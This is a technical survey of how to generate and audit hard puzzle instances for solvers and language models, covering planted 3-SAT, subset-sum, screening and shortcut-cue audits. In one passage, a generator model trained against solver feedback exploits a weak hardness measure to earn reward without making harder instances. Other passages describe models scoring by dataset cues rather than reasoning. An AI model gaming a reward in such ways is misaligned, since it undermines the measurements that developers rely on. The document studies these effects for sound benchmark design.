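zChaff, a solver that searches exhaustively, needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer branchings on naively planted formulas than on those with two hidden assignments. Below 4.25 clauses per variable, WalkSAT took as long on the two-assignment formulas as on ordinary random ones. For Satz, another exhaustive solver, naively planted, two-assignment and random formulas were all about equally hard. Satz always tries "false" first, so it makes no use of the bias in naively planted formulas, and a designer who had tested only with Satz would not have noticed that this bias helps reveal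 the solution.

The repair is incomplete. Once a few variables happen to match one of the two hidden assignments, variables that share clauses with them tend to match it too, and Barthel and colleagues found that WalkSAT's running time on such formulas still grows only as about the number of variables to the power 2.3. A solver that knows how the formulas are built also knows that every clause contains at least one literal that is false under *A*. It can therefore add a copy of each clause with all three literals negated, and search with twice as many constraints.

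In *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) return to a single hidden assignment, *A*, and change the mix of clauses. They accept each clause with probability proportional to *q*^*t*, where *t* is the number of its literals that agree with *A* and *q* is below 1, so clauses that agree strongly with *A* become rarer. Half of all literals agree with *A* when *q*² + *q* = 1, which gives *q* ≈ 0.618.

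| Method | Clauses with 1 agreeing literal | With 2 | With 3 | Literals that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive planting | 43% | 43% | 14% | 57% |
| *A* and its opposite | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reweighted, *q* = 0.618 | 57% | 35% | 7% | 50% |
| Reweighted, *q* = 0.3 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 42% |
| Odd numbers only | 75% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

With *q* = 0.618, WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially in tests with up to 600 variables. Jia and colleagues also tried smaller values of *q*, which make the majority vote point away from the solution. WalkSAT did even worse on these formulas, which they call "deceptive". But deceptive formulas are a poor choice for a solver that might learn the generator's biases. At *q* = 0.3, a solver that follows the minority instead of the majority gets 58% of the literals right, slightly more than following the majority gets under naive planting.

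For the last row of the table, Barthel and colleagues describe formulas that are hard for WalkSAT but easy to solve another way. If every clause has an odd number of agreeing literals, the vote gives no information about the solution and WalkSAT takes exponential time. But each clause is then equivalent to a linear equation about whether a sum is odd or even, and a program can solve the equations together by Gaussian elimination, the school method of eliminating unknowns one at a time. Barthel and colleagues expect hard formulas when the share of clauses with three agreeing literals is between 7.7% and 25%, but not at 25% itself. The setting *q* = 0.618 gives 7.3%, just below that range, so the exponential growth that Jia and colleagues measured may not continue at much larger sizes.

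Balancing single literals still leaves patterns in pairs of literals. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, give a recipe for four-literal clauses that hides those too. Out of every 32 clauses, 12 have one literal that agrees with the planted solution, 12 have two, 4 have three and 4 have four. Half of the single literals then agree, and both literals agree in a quarter of the pairs, exactly as in random clauses. The clauses first differ from random ones in triples, where all three literals agree about 16% of the time instead of 12.5%.

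Feldman and colleagues prove that, for this recipe, any algorithm that works from averages over clauses needs about *n*^(3/2) clauses, ignoring logarithmic factors, to distinguish a planted formula with *n* variables from a random one. Most standard search and optimisation methods work this way, but Gaussian elimination does not. With 10,000 variables, the bound is around a million clauses, while random formulas of this kind become unsolvable at roughly 100,000. With 100 variables, both figures are about 1,000. The theorem therefore gives little protection to a puzzle small enough for a person or a language model to work through by hand.

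Ahmadi and colleagues extend the method to several hidden solutions, with any chosen pattern of differences between them. Gaussian elimination solves their formulas too, unless the generator mixes in some random clauses. In 3-SAT, a hidden assignment violates one in eight of those random clauses, so the puzzle setter either loses the guarantee of a solution or has to ask for an assignment that satisfies most of the clauses.

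Some puzzles need no repair to hide a planted solution. A generator can plant a colouring by giving each point a random colour and drawing lines only between points of different colours. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found that up to a certain number of lines, the resulting graphs have the same properties as purely random ones. They call this *quiet* planting. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) proves a version of the result for a broad class of problems. But quiet planting doesn't guarantee that the puzzle is hard. With five colours, the planted solution becomes easy to find once points have more than 16 lines on average, and with three colours it is easy to find at any number of lines.

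### Random constraint puzzles that become impossible as they grow

Drawing constraints at random and keeping the solvable instances avoids planting a solution, but this method fails for a large family of puzzles as they grow. In the standard random models, each variable takes one of *m* values, and each constraint links two variables and forbids a random share of their *m*² value pairs. Achlioptas, Kirousis and colleagues (1997) proved in *Random Constraint Satisfaction* that if *m* stays fixed and the forbidden share is at least 1/*m*, nearly all sufficiently large instances are unsolvable for a trivial reason.

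That reason is a *flawed* variable. A value is flawed if some neighbouring variable has no value compatible with it, and a variable is flawed if all its values are. Suppose there are 1,000 variables with ten values each, every two variables share a constraint, and each constraint forbids half of the 100 pairs. The chance that a particular constraint rules out a particular value is about 1 in 1,700. But each variable has 999 neighbours, so a value has about a 45% chance of being flawed. The chance that all ten values of a variable are flawed is then about 1 in 3,100, and roughly 27% of instances contain a flawed variable.

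Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (2001), in a paper also called *Random Constraint Satisfaction*, derived this estimate and tested it. They found flawed variables in 272 of 1,000 such instances, and in every instance with 1,500 variables. When each variable had only about 19 neighbours, they found none even with 4,000 variables, and they estimated that flaws would appear in samples of 1,000 only beyond 10^17 variables. Every set of experiments in their survey of conference papers from 1994 to 1997 used at least some settings covered by the theorem, but mostly at sizes too small for it to matter. Puzzles for language models are usually small as well. A designer who makes puzzles harder by adding more variables and linking them all risks creating flawed variables, which a program can find quickly without any search.

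Gent and colleagues' generator prevents flawed values by building some structure into each constraint. Defining "flawless" correctly took several attempts. According to the lecture slides *Flawed and Flawless Problems*, a third-year student discovered that two supposedly equivalent definitions were different. *Consistency and Random Constraint Satisfaction Models* (2011) later showed that even flawless instances can contain small, easily detected contradictions when the constraints are tight.

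Another remedy, Model RB, lets the number of values grow with the number of variables. To plant a solution, the generator first allows the combination of values that the solution needs in each constraint, then chooses the remaining allowed combinations at random. Zhou (2021), in *Hiding solutions in model RB*, proves that planting one or two solutions this way leaves the distribution of the number of solutions essentially unchanged in large instances. Because solutions are spread evenly rather than clumped, planting cannot favour rich clusters. Zhou concludes that such puzzles are as hard as unplanted ones.

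### Asking for a solution or for yes or no

A planted puzzle always has a solution, so the natural task is to find it. Yang and colleagues chose this task for NPPC because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question without reasoning. But a solver that knows every puzzle is solvable never has to recognise an impossible one. Testing that ability requires unsolvable puzzles, and planting doesn't help to make them. The generator has to search each candidate exhaustively to confirm that it has no solution.

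Solvable and unsolvable puzzles must also look alike, or the solver can tell them apart without solving any. Naively planted 3-SAT formulas don't meet this requirement. At 20 clauses per variable, the squared difference between the number of plain and negated appearances of a variable averages about 133 in a naively planted formula and 60 in a random one. A solver could answer "solvable" whenever the counts are lopsided.

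The safest approach is to build the puzzles in pairs. For subset-sum, both puzzles can use the same list with different targets, so a solver can't tell from the list which one is solvable. The generator gets the solvable target by summing a subset of the list. For the other target, it sums a random subset of a second list, drawn with the same settings, and uses a meet-in-the-middle search to check that no subset of the first list has that sum. With 20 numbers up to 2^20, about three in four mid-range targets have no solution, so the generator soon finds one.

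The two targets should also give similar results on quick tests. In the list 11, 18, 25, 39, 46, 52, the target 103 has a solution and 104 does not. Checking remainders after division by 7 cuts the selections for 103 to ten, but it rules out 104 almost immediately. The target 61 is better to pair with 103 on this test. It has no solution either, but it leaves the same remainder as 103 and the same ten selections.

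A generator can turn a 3-SAT formula with exactly one solution into two nearly identical formulas, one solvable and one not. It picks three variables and makes the unsolvable formula by adding the one clause on them that the solution violates. For the solvable formula, it instead adds a clause on the same variables with different negations, which the solution satisfies. It then shuffles the clauses so that the new one isn't always last.

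Scoring by pairs further discourages guessing. A solver that always answers "yes" gets half of the single questions right but none of the pairs, and a solver that flips a coin gets a quarter of the pairs. The evaluator should present the two puzzles separately, because a solver that sees both and knows the format can deduce one answer from the other.

### When to require a single solution

A puzzle needs a single solution if the checker only compares submissions with a stored answer. Deduction puzzles such as Sudoku need one too, since each entry is supposed to follow from the clues. Subset-sum and 3-SAT puzzles can have more than one solution because the checker can verify any of them, though requiring a single solution rules out puzzles that are easy because many answers work.

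To ensure that each puzzle has only one solution, the generator plants a solution, searches for a second one, and rejects the puzzle if it finds any. This removes about a quarter of the candidates for 20 numbers up to 2^20, and about a tenth for numbers up to 3.2 million.

In 3-SAT, naive planting makes it hard to give a puzzle a unique solution without revealing much of it. A variable in the planted solution can be flipped unless it supplies the only true literal in some clause. Under naive planting, each appearance of a variable has a 1-in-7 chance of being the only true literal in its clause, so at 4.25 clauses per variable, about 16% of the variables can be flipped on their own. With 100 variables, it takes about 16 clauses per variable to reduce the chance that at least one variable can be flipped to roughly one in ten, but at that density a majority vote gets about 84% of the assignment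 right. Reweighting with *q* = 0.618 achieves the same one-in-ten chance at about 12 clauses per variable without biasing the vote. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) describes another family of puzzles in which planting is quiet and, for some settings, most instances have only one solution.

A game position has the equivalent of a unique solution when it has a single best move. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game whose name Epoch AI keeps secret. A program plays random games to the midgame and keeps only the positions with one best next move. The checker can then compare the model's move with an answer key, without judging whether a different move is equally good.

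This kind of filter also removes every position with several equally good moves, and the positions it keeps may include many in which the best move is obvious, such as capturing an undefended piece. If so, a solver that always played the most obvious capture would score better than chance. Epoch AI keeps the positions private to make it harder for developers to prepare for the test, so outsiders can't check how often that strategy would work.

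## Screening out easy instances and searching for hard ones

A designer can find out whether an obvious method solves a puzzle by running that method. *Screening* applies this test to every candidate before release:

1. Collect cheap solvers, at least one for each shortcut the designer wants to block.
2. Give each solver a fixed budget, counted in guesses or steps.
3. Run all of them on each new instance, and reject the instance if any of them solves it.
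4. Record which solvers succeeded and what share of the candidates they rejected.
5. Draw a new instance and repeat until enough have survived.

Counting the budget in seconds is a mistake because a faster computer would reject more instances, and the same settings and seed would then produce a different set of puzzles.

### A battery for subset-sum

Suppose a generator draws 20 numbers and plants a solution by flipping a coin for each one. Rough calculations give the share of candidates that four cheap solvers would reject:

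| Solver and budget | Numbers up to 100 | Numbers up to 2^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, 10,000 subsets | nearly all | about 1% |
| Greedy choice, one run | over a third | almost none |
| All pairs and triples, included or left out | 5–10% | about 0.3% |
| Dynamic programming, 1 million steps | all | none |

When the numbers are small, dynamic programming solves every candidate, so drawing again doesn't help and the designer has to change the settings. The problem is immediately visible in the log. When the numbers range up to 2^20, the four solvers together reject between 1% and 2% of candidates, so screening adds very little work for the generator.

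Whether to add lattice reduction to the battery is harder to decide, because it could remove most of the candidates. The answer depends on who will attempt the puzzle. A person or a model working in text cannot carry out lattice reduction by hand, so it is not a shortcut for them. A battery meant for solvers with code would also have to include meet-in-the-middle, which would screen out every 20-number list.

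The battery also has to suit the length of the list. With six numbers, every subset either contains at most three of them or leaves out at most three, so the test of pairs and triples is an exhaustive search. It rejects every solvable six-number puzzle, including the list 11, 18, 25, 39, 46, 52 with the target 103.

Screening would have quickly shown that random guessing can solve puzzles at the published settings. On a typical 18-number puzzle from Li and colleagues' benchmark setting, 100 random guesses succeed about 60% of the time, and 1,000 almost always do. At the top level of NPPC, guessing takes about 10 million additions on average, which is less work than plain dynamic programming.

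### Small integers and common strings

In *Programming Puzzles*, Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021) screened a much more varied collection. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns "True" when it receives a correct answer. One asks for a list of moves that solves the Tower of Hanoi, and another asks for a factor of a 60-digit number. During design, a program tried small integers and common strings as answers, to catch puzzles that a trivial guess could solve.

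A later project needed a stricter filter because language models were writing the puzzles. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, discarded a puzzle if any of the following answers solved it:

- for whole numbers, every integer from −10 to 100;
- for decimals, 13 values between −100 and 100;
- for text, "cat", "dog", "aa", "ab", "foo", "bar", "baz" and a single space;
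- for lists, every list of up to three items from a short menu, which for integers means the numbers −3 to 3 and 400 possible lists.

They treated every puzzle with a true-or-false answer as trivial by definition, since a solver can try both answers. This assumes the solver can run the checker before submitting. A solver with only one submission would have to guess, and would be right half the time.

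The filter removed about half of the generated puzzles, including duplicates and malformed code as well as trivial puzzles. Some very easy puzzles still got through. In one, the task is to find a number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added. The answer, 124,653, takes a single subtraction to find but lies outside the tested range. In another, any text containing the digit 5 is a solution, but none of the eight test strings contains a 5.

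### Hardness relative to a solver

An instance that survives screening has only resisted certain solvers within certain budgets. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, argue that no single instance is hard in itself, because some program could simply store its answer. They define the hardness of an instance *I* for a solver *S* as the processor time that *S* needs to solve it on a fixed machine. For a *solver portfolio*, a set of different solvers, the hardness is the time of the fastest:

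min ( time(*S*₁, *I*), …, time(*S*ₖ, *I*) )

One test formula encodes the claim that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no two sharing a hole. MiniSat, a standard solver for problems like 3-SAT, failed to refute it in 60 seconds. CaDiCaL, a similar solver, refuted it in 0.009 seconds after another program had detected the formula's symmetry (swapping any two pigeons leaves it unchanged). The formula therefore counts as easy for any portfolio that includes this combination.

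*Instance complexity*, a theory that Orponen, Ko, Schöning and Watanabe published in 1994, offers a formal way around the objection about stored answers. *Certificate-Sensitive Subset Sum* (2025) draws on it. The theory measures an instance by the length of the shortest program that solves it within a time limit. The program may decline to answer other instances, but it must never answer them wrongly. An instance is easy if its shortest such program is much shorter than the instance. The definition is useful, but it isn't a practical test because nobody can search all short programs.

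In practice, researchers measure effort. Running time is the most direct measure, but it depends on the machine and what else the machine is running. Fravel and colleagues found that instances that seemed hard on a busy computing cluster often weren't when timed again on a quiet machine. Counting *search nodes* (the partial solutions a solver explores) or *conflicts* (the dead ends where it has to back up) avoids this problem. Both counts still depend on the solver, and a solver that does more computation at each node may explore fewer nodes yet take more time.

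For subset-sum, a natural measure of a solver's work is the number of distinct sums it has to write down. *Beyond Worst-Case Subset Sum* (2025) uses lists of 48 numbers to test a solver that merges equal sums. Merging saved work only when the numbers had fewer than about 32 binary digits, which corresponds to a density above about 1.5.

### The peak in random 3-SAT

The number of clauses per variable has a large effect on how hard a random 3-SAT formula is to solve. When this ratio is low, most formulas have many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When it is high, most formulas have no solution, and the solver runs into contradictions after a few choices. The hardest formulas lie in between, near a threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable, above which large formulas almost always have no solution.

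A simple count puts that point too high. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has on average

2^*n* × (7/8)^*m*

solutions. This falls to 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable. But a 200-variable formula with 4.27 clauses per variable has about 5 × 10^10 solutions on average, even though many such formulas have none. A minority of formulas with huge clumps of solutions raises the average.

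*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports measurements of the solver Glucose on 8,000 random formulas. With 100 variables, formulas with 4.0 to 4.5 clauses per variable caused about 29 times as many conflicts as formulas with 3.0 to 3.5. With 200 variables, they caused about 440 times as many. The ratio of clauses to variables therefore matters more as formulas grow. A formula with 10 variables has only 1,024 assignments to try, whatever the ratio.

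If the puzzle is to decide whether a formula is solvable, the generator can aim for the threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable and get a mixture of solvable and unsolvable formulas. If every formula must be solvable, random ones just below the threshold are not the hardest choice. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) points out that survey propagation can solve such formulas even with more than 100,000 variables. The paper looks for the hardest solvable formulas at or above the threshold, where the generator has to plant the solution and balance the clauses to hide it.

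### Language models near the threshold

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models also struggle most near the threshold, using about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables. In one version, each variable became a dish and each clause a diner with likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose a menu that satisfied everyone or report that none existed. Most models did well at low and high ratios but fell to about 10% accuracy in between. DeepSeek R1, an early 2025 model trained to reason at length, did better near the threshold than the others did on the easy formulas.

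The pattern disappeared with larger formulas. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested models on 75-variable formulas with 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Most models classified nearly every formula as solvable, so their accuracy fell from close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where that answer is right, to close to zero at 5.0 and above, where it is wrong. GPT-5 and OpenAI's older model o1 did better at high ratios, but neither reproduced the sharp change at the threshold.

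The two studies used different models and prompts, so formula size may not explain the whole difference. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may default to answering that no solution exists when a formula is long, which would raise accuracy at high ratios without any search. A test that varies only the ratio can't distinguish this habit from reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues therefore changed one literal or clause in each unsolvable formula to make a solvable partner, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, though it finished only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs within the time limit.

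### Searching for hard instances

Even at the threshold, random formulas are not the hardest of their size. Fravel and colleagues search for hard instances instead of drawing them at random. They describe each instance as a list of numbers, which an optimisation program proposes. A solver attempts each instance, and the program uses the solving time to choose its next proposals, without needing information about why an instance is slow to solve.

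Their procedure has three stages. The researcher first picks a size at which a random instance takes 100 to 200 milliseconds. Then 20 optimisation programs compete, each with two runs of 15,000 attempts, and the best two or three kinds of program continue with five runs of 100,000 attempts each. Finally, the researcher times the winning instances again on a single machine. If the solver makes random choices, the researcher also uses new random seeds, because an instance may be slow only for the seeds used in the search.

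For 3-SAT, each instance had 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, encoded as 3,000 integers that each named one literal. The portfolio contained MiniSat, CaDiCaL with its symmetry detector, and CryptoMiniSat, which can also handle the odd-or-even equations that defeat ordinary search. The study covered three other problems:

| Problem | Hardest instance from search | Hardest random draw | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
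| 3-SAT, 200 variables | 12.0 s | 0.47 s | 26 times |
| Shortest round trip, 20 cities | 13.5 s (8.0 s on new seeds) | 0.70 s (0.79 s) | 19 times (10 times) |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 points | 1.12 s (0.48 s) | 0.35 s (0.28 s) | 3.2 times (1.8 times) |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs and 5 machines | 238.6 s (235.3 s) | 4.5 s | 53 times |

The 26-fold gain for 3-SAT is measured against a random draw that took 0.47 seconds to solve. That draw came from a second encoding, which also varied the number of clauses. With the clause count fixed at 1,000, or 5 per variable, the hardest random formula took only 0.07 seconds. A single ordinary formula drawn at the threshold took 0.94 seconds, twice as long as the hardest random draw in the comparison, so a generator that already used the threshold would gain only about 13-fold from the search.

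The search also found the threshold without having it as an input. When the search could vary the number of clauses, the hardest formula it found had about 4.4 clauses per variable and took 11.1 seconds to solve. That was longer than 78% of the 498 formulas of similar size from past solver competitions. The competition formulas that took at least as long all came from families that experts had designed to be hard.

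Flow-shop scheduling gave the largest gain. Every job passes through the machines in the same order, each machine handles one job at a time, and the solver must prove that it has found the schedule that finishes earliest. The search targeted IBM's CP Optimizer, but the hardest instance it found was also too hard for Google's CP-SAT, which found a schedule but could not prove it optimal in 600 seconds.

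In the Hamiltonian-cycle problem, the solver looks for a closed route that visits every point once. The search found sparse graphs that just fail to have such a route, but the gain was small and nearly halved on new seeds. Fravel and colleagues can't tell whether the gain was small because of the low number of points, the encoding or the search budget. The time for one of the round-trip instances fell even more on new seeds, from 9.97 seconds to 1.31.

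These results are most useful to a puzzle designer as a warning about random drawing. The search produces only a few extreme instances, but a generator has to produce thousands. The recommended procedure also takes a few hundred to a few thousand processor-hours per problem. The hardest 3-SAT formulas have no solution, so they can't serve as puzzles that ask for one. A designer would have to change the step that turns the integers into a formula so that it plants a solution.

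*The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) describes a search over programs instead of lists of numbers. A language model repeatedly rewrites a short program that outputs an instance, and the program's score depends on how much worse a chosen rule of thumb does on that instance than the best possible solution. A person can read such a program and may be able to adapt it to larger instances, which is hardly possible with a list of 3,000 integers.

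### Training a model to write hard instances

A search has to start again whenever the problem or its size changes. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to write hard instances directly. The instances are mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which the goal is to minimize or maximize a linear function under linear constraints, and some of the variables must be whole numbers.

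For each prompt, the model writes 64 instances of a named type and size. A solver called SCIP, which stays the same throughout training, attempts them. The reward for each instance is

*V* × (0.70 × hardness + 0.15 × size + 0.15 × diversity),

where *V* is 1 for a valid, solvable instance and 0 otherwise. The size term rewards staying close to the requested size, so the model can't earn much by simply writing longer problems. Three quarters of the hardness score comes from the number of search nodes, on a logarithmic scale: one node earns nothing, about 70 earn half and 5,000 or more earn full marks. The rest comes from the gap between the best solution and the bound SCIP has proved before it starts to branch.

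The timing of that measurement matters because a badly written problem can look harder than it is. Suppose a warehouse may ship goods only if it is open. If the constraint uses an unnecessarily large constant, a solver that temporarily allows fractions can open a thousandth of the warehouse and ship everything. This gives a poor bound but doesn't make the decision harder. SCIP repairs many such weaknesses before branching, so Singla and colleagues measure the gap after those repairs. When they trained a version with a different solver, HiGHS, and measured the gap earlier, the model exploited this weakness. SCIP and the commercial solver Gurobi solved between a third and over half of its instances without branching, compared with at most 6% for HiGHS.

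With the later measurement, training a 12-billion-parameter model raised the median number of search nodes by 1.7 to 5 times for problems of choosing warehouse locations, and by 1.9 to 4.5 times for problems of splitting a network into two groups with the heaviest links between them. The trained model's instances were also generally harder than the untrained model's for HiGHS and Gurobi, which were not used in this training. But every model's instances of a third problem, packing items into several knapsacks, stayed easy. This problem is closely related to subset-sum.

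The trained model generates new instances without a solver, so it can produce many with little compute. They still need screening because some are too easy. Among warehouse problems with 171 to 225 variables, the median instance took 391 nodes to solve, but some took only one.

### What screening misses and what it changes

Screening blocks only the shortcuts that the designer thought to test for. Adding a solver protects against the methods it uses, but a later solver may use a different one. The solver march, which looks ahead before each choice, needed 0.63 seconds for the 3-SAT formula that took the three-solver portfolio 12 seconds. Fravel and colleagues then added march to the portfolio, replaced MiniSat with a newer solver, and repeated the search. The hardest formula they found took every solver at least 1.36 seconds.

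Rejecting instances also changes the mix of puzzles. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 solvable and 1,000 unsolvable subset-sum puzzles, and 400 of the solvable ones are rejected because fast solvers find answers to them. These solvers can't prove that a puzzle has no solution, so all 1,000 unsolvable puzzles remain, and a solver that always answers "no" scores 62.5%. Building puzzles in pairs, one solvable and one unsolvable, and rejecting both members together keeps the answers balanced.

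A filter can also remove the hardest instances. Haluptzok and colleagues kept a generated puzzle only if a language model solved it within 128 attempts, which left mostly shorter puzzles. The benchmark in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) excludes every instance that its reference solver can't settle in 256 seconds. Both rules ensure that the answers are known, but they also exclude any instance too hard for the solver used as the filter. The designer should report how many instances each filter removed and compare them with those kept.

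The most serious limit for tests of language models is that the models may find different puzzles hard than a conventional solver does. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared two families of unsolvable formulas with almost the same number of clauses per variable. Both encode odd-or-even constraints on a network. The network is a ladder in one family, which keeps the contradiction easy to prove, and tangled in the other. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose needed a median of 117 conflicts for the ladders and 5,550 for the tangled networks.

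Neither family was consistently easier for the three language models tested. Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on the ladders and Mistral Large 3 was 17 points more accurate, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. All these formulas are unsolvable, so accuracy is how often a model answered "unsatisfiable", and most of the scores were below 50%. The models may not have been solving either family, so these results are weak evidence about models that can. The results are still good evidence that a solver's conflict count doesn't predict these models' scores.

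Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in five pigeonhole formulas, which leaves the logic untouched and should have little effect on a conventional solver. Llama 3.3 had judged all five formulas correctly in their standard form, but it judged only 7% of the rewritten versions correctly. A designer who screens puzzles with algorithms should therefore also test them on a few language models, in more than one wording. This is different from rewriting the puzzles until those models fail, which introduces its own bias.

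Published difficulty labels can be just as misleading. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on Solo, a version of Sudoku, GPT-5 solved all five "normal" puzzles and four of five "hard" ones, but none of the five "easy" ones. Five puzzles per level is a small sample, and the zero could come from a misunderstanding about the format, but not from the difficulty of the grids.

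## Auditing the whole set and its checker

Screening looks at one instance at a time, so it can't detect a pattern that runs across thousands of them. Suppose a subset-sum set asks only whether a solution exists, and each list has 20 numbers up to 2^20. For the solvable half, the generator adds up a random subset. For the other half, it draws targets evenly between zero and the total and keeps those that no subset reaches. Each instance may be perfectly sound. But the sums of random subsets cluster around half the total, while the other targets fall anywhere, so a solver that answers "yes" whenever the target lies between 30% and 70% of the total is right about three times in four. (Building the puzzles in matched pairs removes this pattern.)

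To find such patterns before release, an auditor gives crude solvers less than they should need and checks whether they still beat chance.

### What a guesser would score

The simplest solver ignores the puzzle and always gives the most common answer, and its score is the guessing rate. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) audited several tests of whether models understand pictures and videos. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one. A model can learn these patterns and answer without using the picture or video.

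A score means little without the guessing rate beside it. If a solver really solves a share *s* of the puzzles and guesses the rest at a rate *g*, its score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

On a balanced yes-or-no set, a score of 70% therefore corresponds to solving 40% of the puzzles. On a set where always answering "no" scores 62.5%, as in the unevenly screened set described earlier, the same score corresponds to solving 20%.

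Answers should balance within every setting as well as overall. If 80% of the short lists are solvable and 80% of the long ones are unsolvable, the set looks balanced, but a solver that looks only at list length scores 80%.

The audit needs enough puzzles to distinguish a pattern from luck. On a balanced yes-or-no set, the standard error of a guesser's score is 5 percentage points with 100 puzzles and 1.6 points with 1,000. A crude solver that scores 55% on 100 puzzles may be lucky, but the same score on 1,000 puzzles is strong evidence of a cue. A generator can easily produce thousands of extra puzzles for the audit.

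### Answering from part of the puzzle

Another test, called a *partial-input baseline*, hides information the solver needs. In yes-or-no subset-sum, a solver that sees only the list or only the target should do no better than chance. The method became well known in tasks where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) cites two 2018 studies that predicted the answer from the second sentence alone.

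Asking a model to attempt the reduced puzzle shows what it can already answer, but not what it could learn from the set. Brown and colleagues therefore train a model on the test. They split the set into five parts, train a small language model on the text and answers of four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored the model on every part, always without the pictures.

This training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. A program writes the questions for both sets from templates. The score hardly changed on MMMU, whose knowledge-heavy questions don't come from templates. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures, but Brown and colleagues attribute that mostly to knowledge it already had.

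The training step can find cues that a plain attempt misses. Before training, the small model scored about 25 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and about 24 on MMStar, which its designers had filtered to require vision. Training raised the first score by 13.6 points and the second by 5.4. Puzzle generators also fill in templates, so their designers should expect similar patterns.

A puzzle set can contain shortcuts even if a model that sees only part of each puzzle does no better than chance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a two-sentence test that hides each answer in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. Neither word reveals the answer alone, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence. A faulty subset-sum generator could create a similar shortcut by accident if the target and the list's total were both odd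 or both even in every solvable puzzle, and one odd and the other even in every unsolvable one. An audit that hid either the list or the target would miss this pattern. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such audits, gives the same warning about near-chance results.

Beating chance shows that a cue exists, but not that a particular model uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests for such use in models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. The test moves the cue in the record of the run and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. A puzzle designer can do something similar by moving the solution numbers to the front of the list. If a model's accuracy rises, the model is using their position.

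### A classifier that sees only surface features

To catch a cue that spans the whole puzzle, the auditor can train a simple classifier on a few surface features of each puzzle. For subset-sum, useful features include the count of numbers, the largest number, the target as a share of the total, whether the target and total are both odd or both even, and the length of the text. Such a classifier can't search for a subset, so if it clearly beats guessing on new puzzles, the features partly predict the answers.

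Brown and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. On VSI-Bench it scored 43.0%, against 34.0% for a baseline that used only how often each answer occurs in each task. The forest also measures how much each feature contributes to its predictions. For questions about an object's size, the typical size of that kind of object had an importance of 0.968 out of 1. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size, so the designer could drop questions about them or look for dishwashers of more unusual sizes.

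*Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a follow-up test that reverses the cues. In TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, true answers are more likely to open with a negation, hedge and be longer. The follow-up test uses 131 new questions in which the false answer has these features and the true one is a plain assertion, plus another 131 written without instructions about style. A classifier that relies on style should do much worse on the reversed set than on the natural one. Puzzle generators can produce reversed sets automatically, for instance by giving solvable puzzles the target range that previously indicated "no solution".

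### Near-perfect scores until the sampling changed

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how well a model can do by relying on such cues. Each puzzle gives facts and rules about a person called Alice, and the model must decide whether a further statement follows. For example, Alice is calm, anyone calm is brave, and anyone brave and tall is proud. It follows that Alice is brave, but not that she is proud, because nothing given implies that she is tall. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has up to four rules per adjective, and needs at most six steps of reasoning.

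A program can easily solve these puzzles by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions hold until nothing new follows. Zhang and colleagues manually set the parameters of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, so that it carried out this procedure. It solved every puzzle, so any failure after training would not be due to a lack of capacity.

They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on puzzles from one of two samplers. One draws the facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. The other first decides which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either sampler can produce any puzzle in the space. Each supplied 560,000 puzzles, divided between training and testing. The table shows the trained models' accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

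| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

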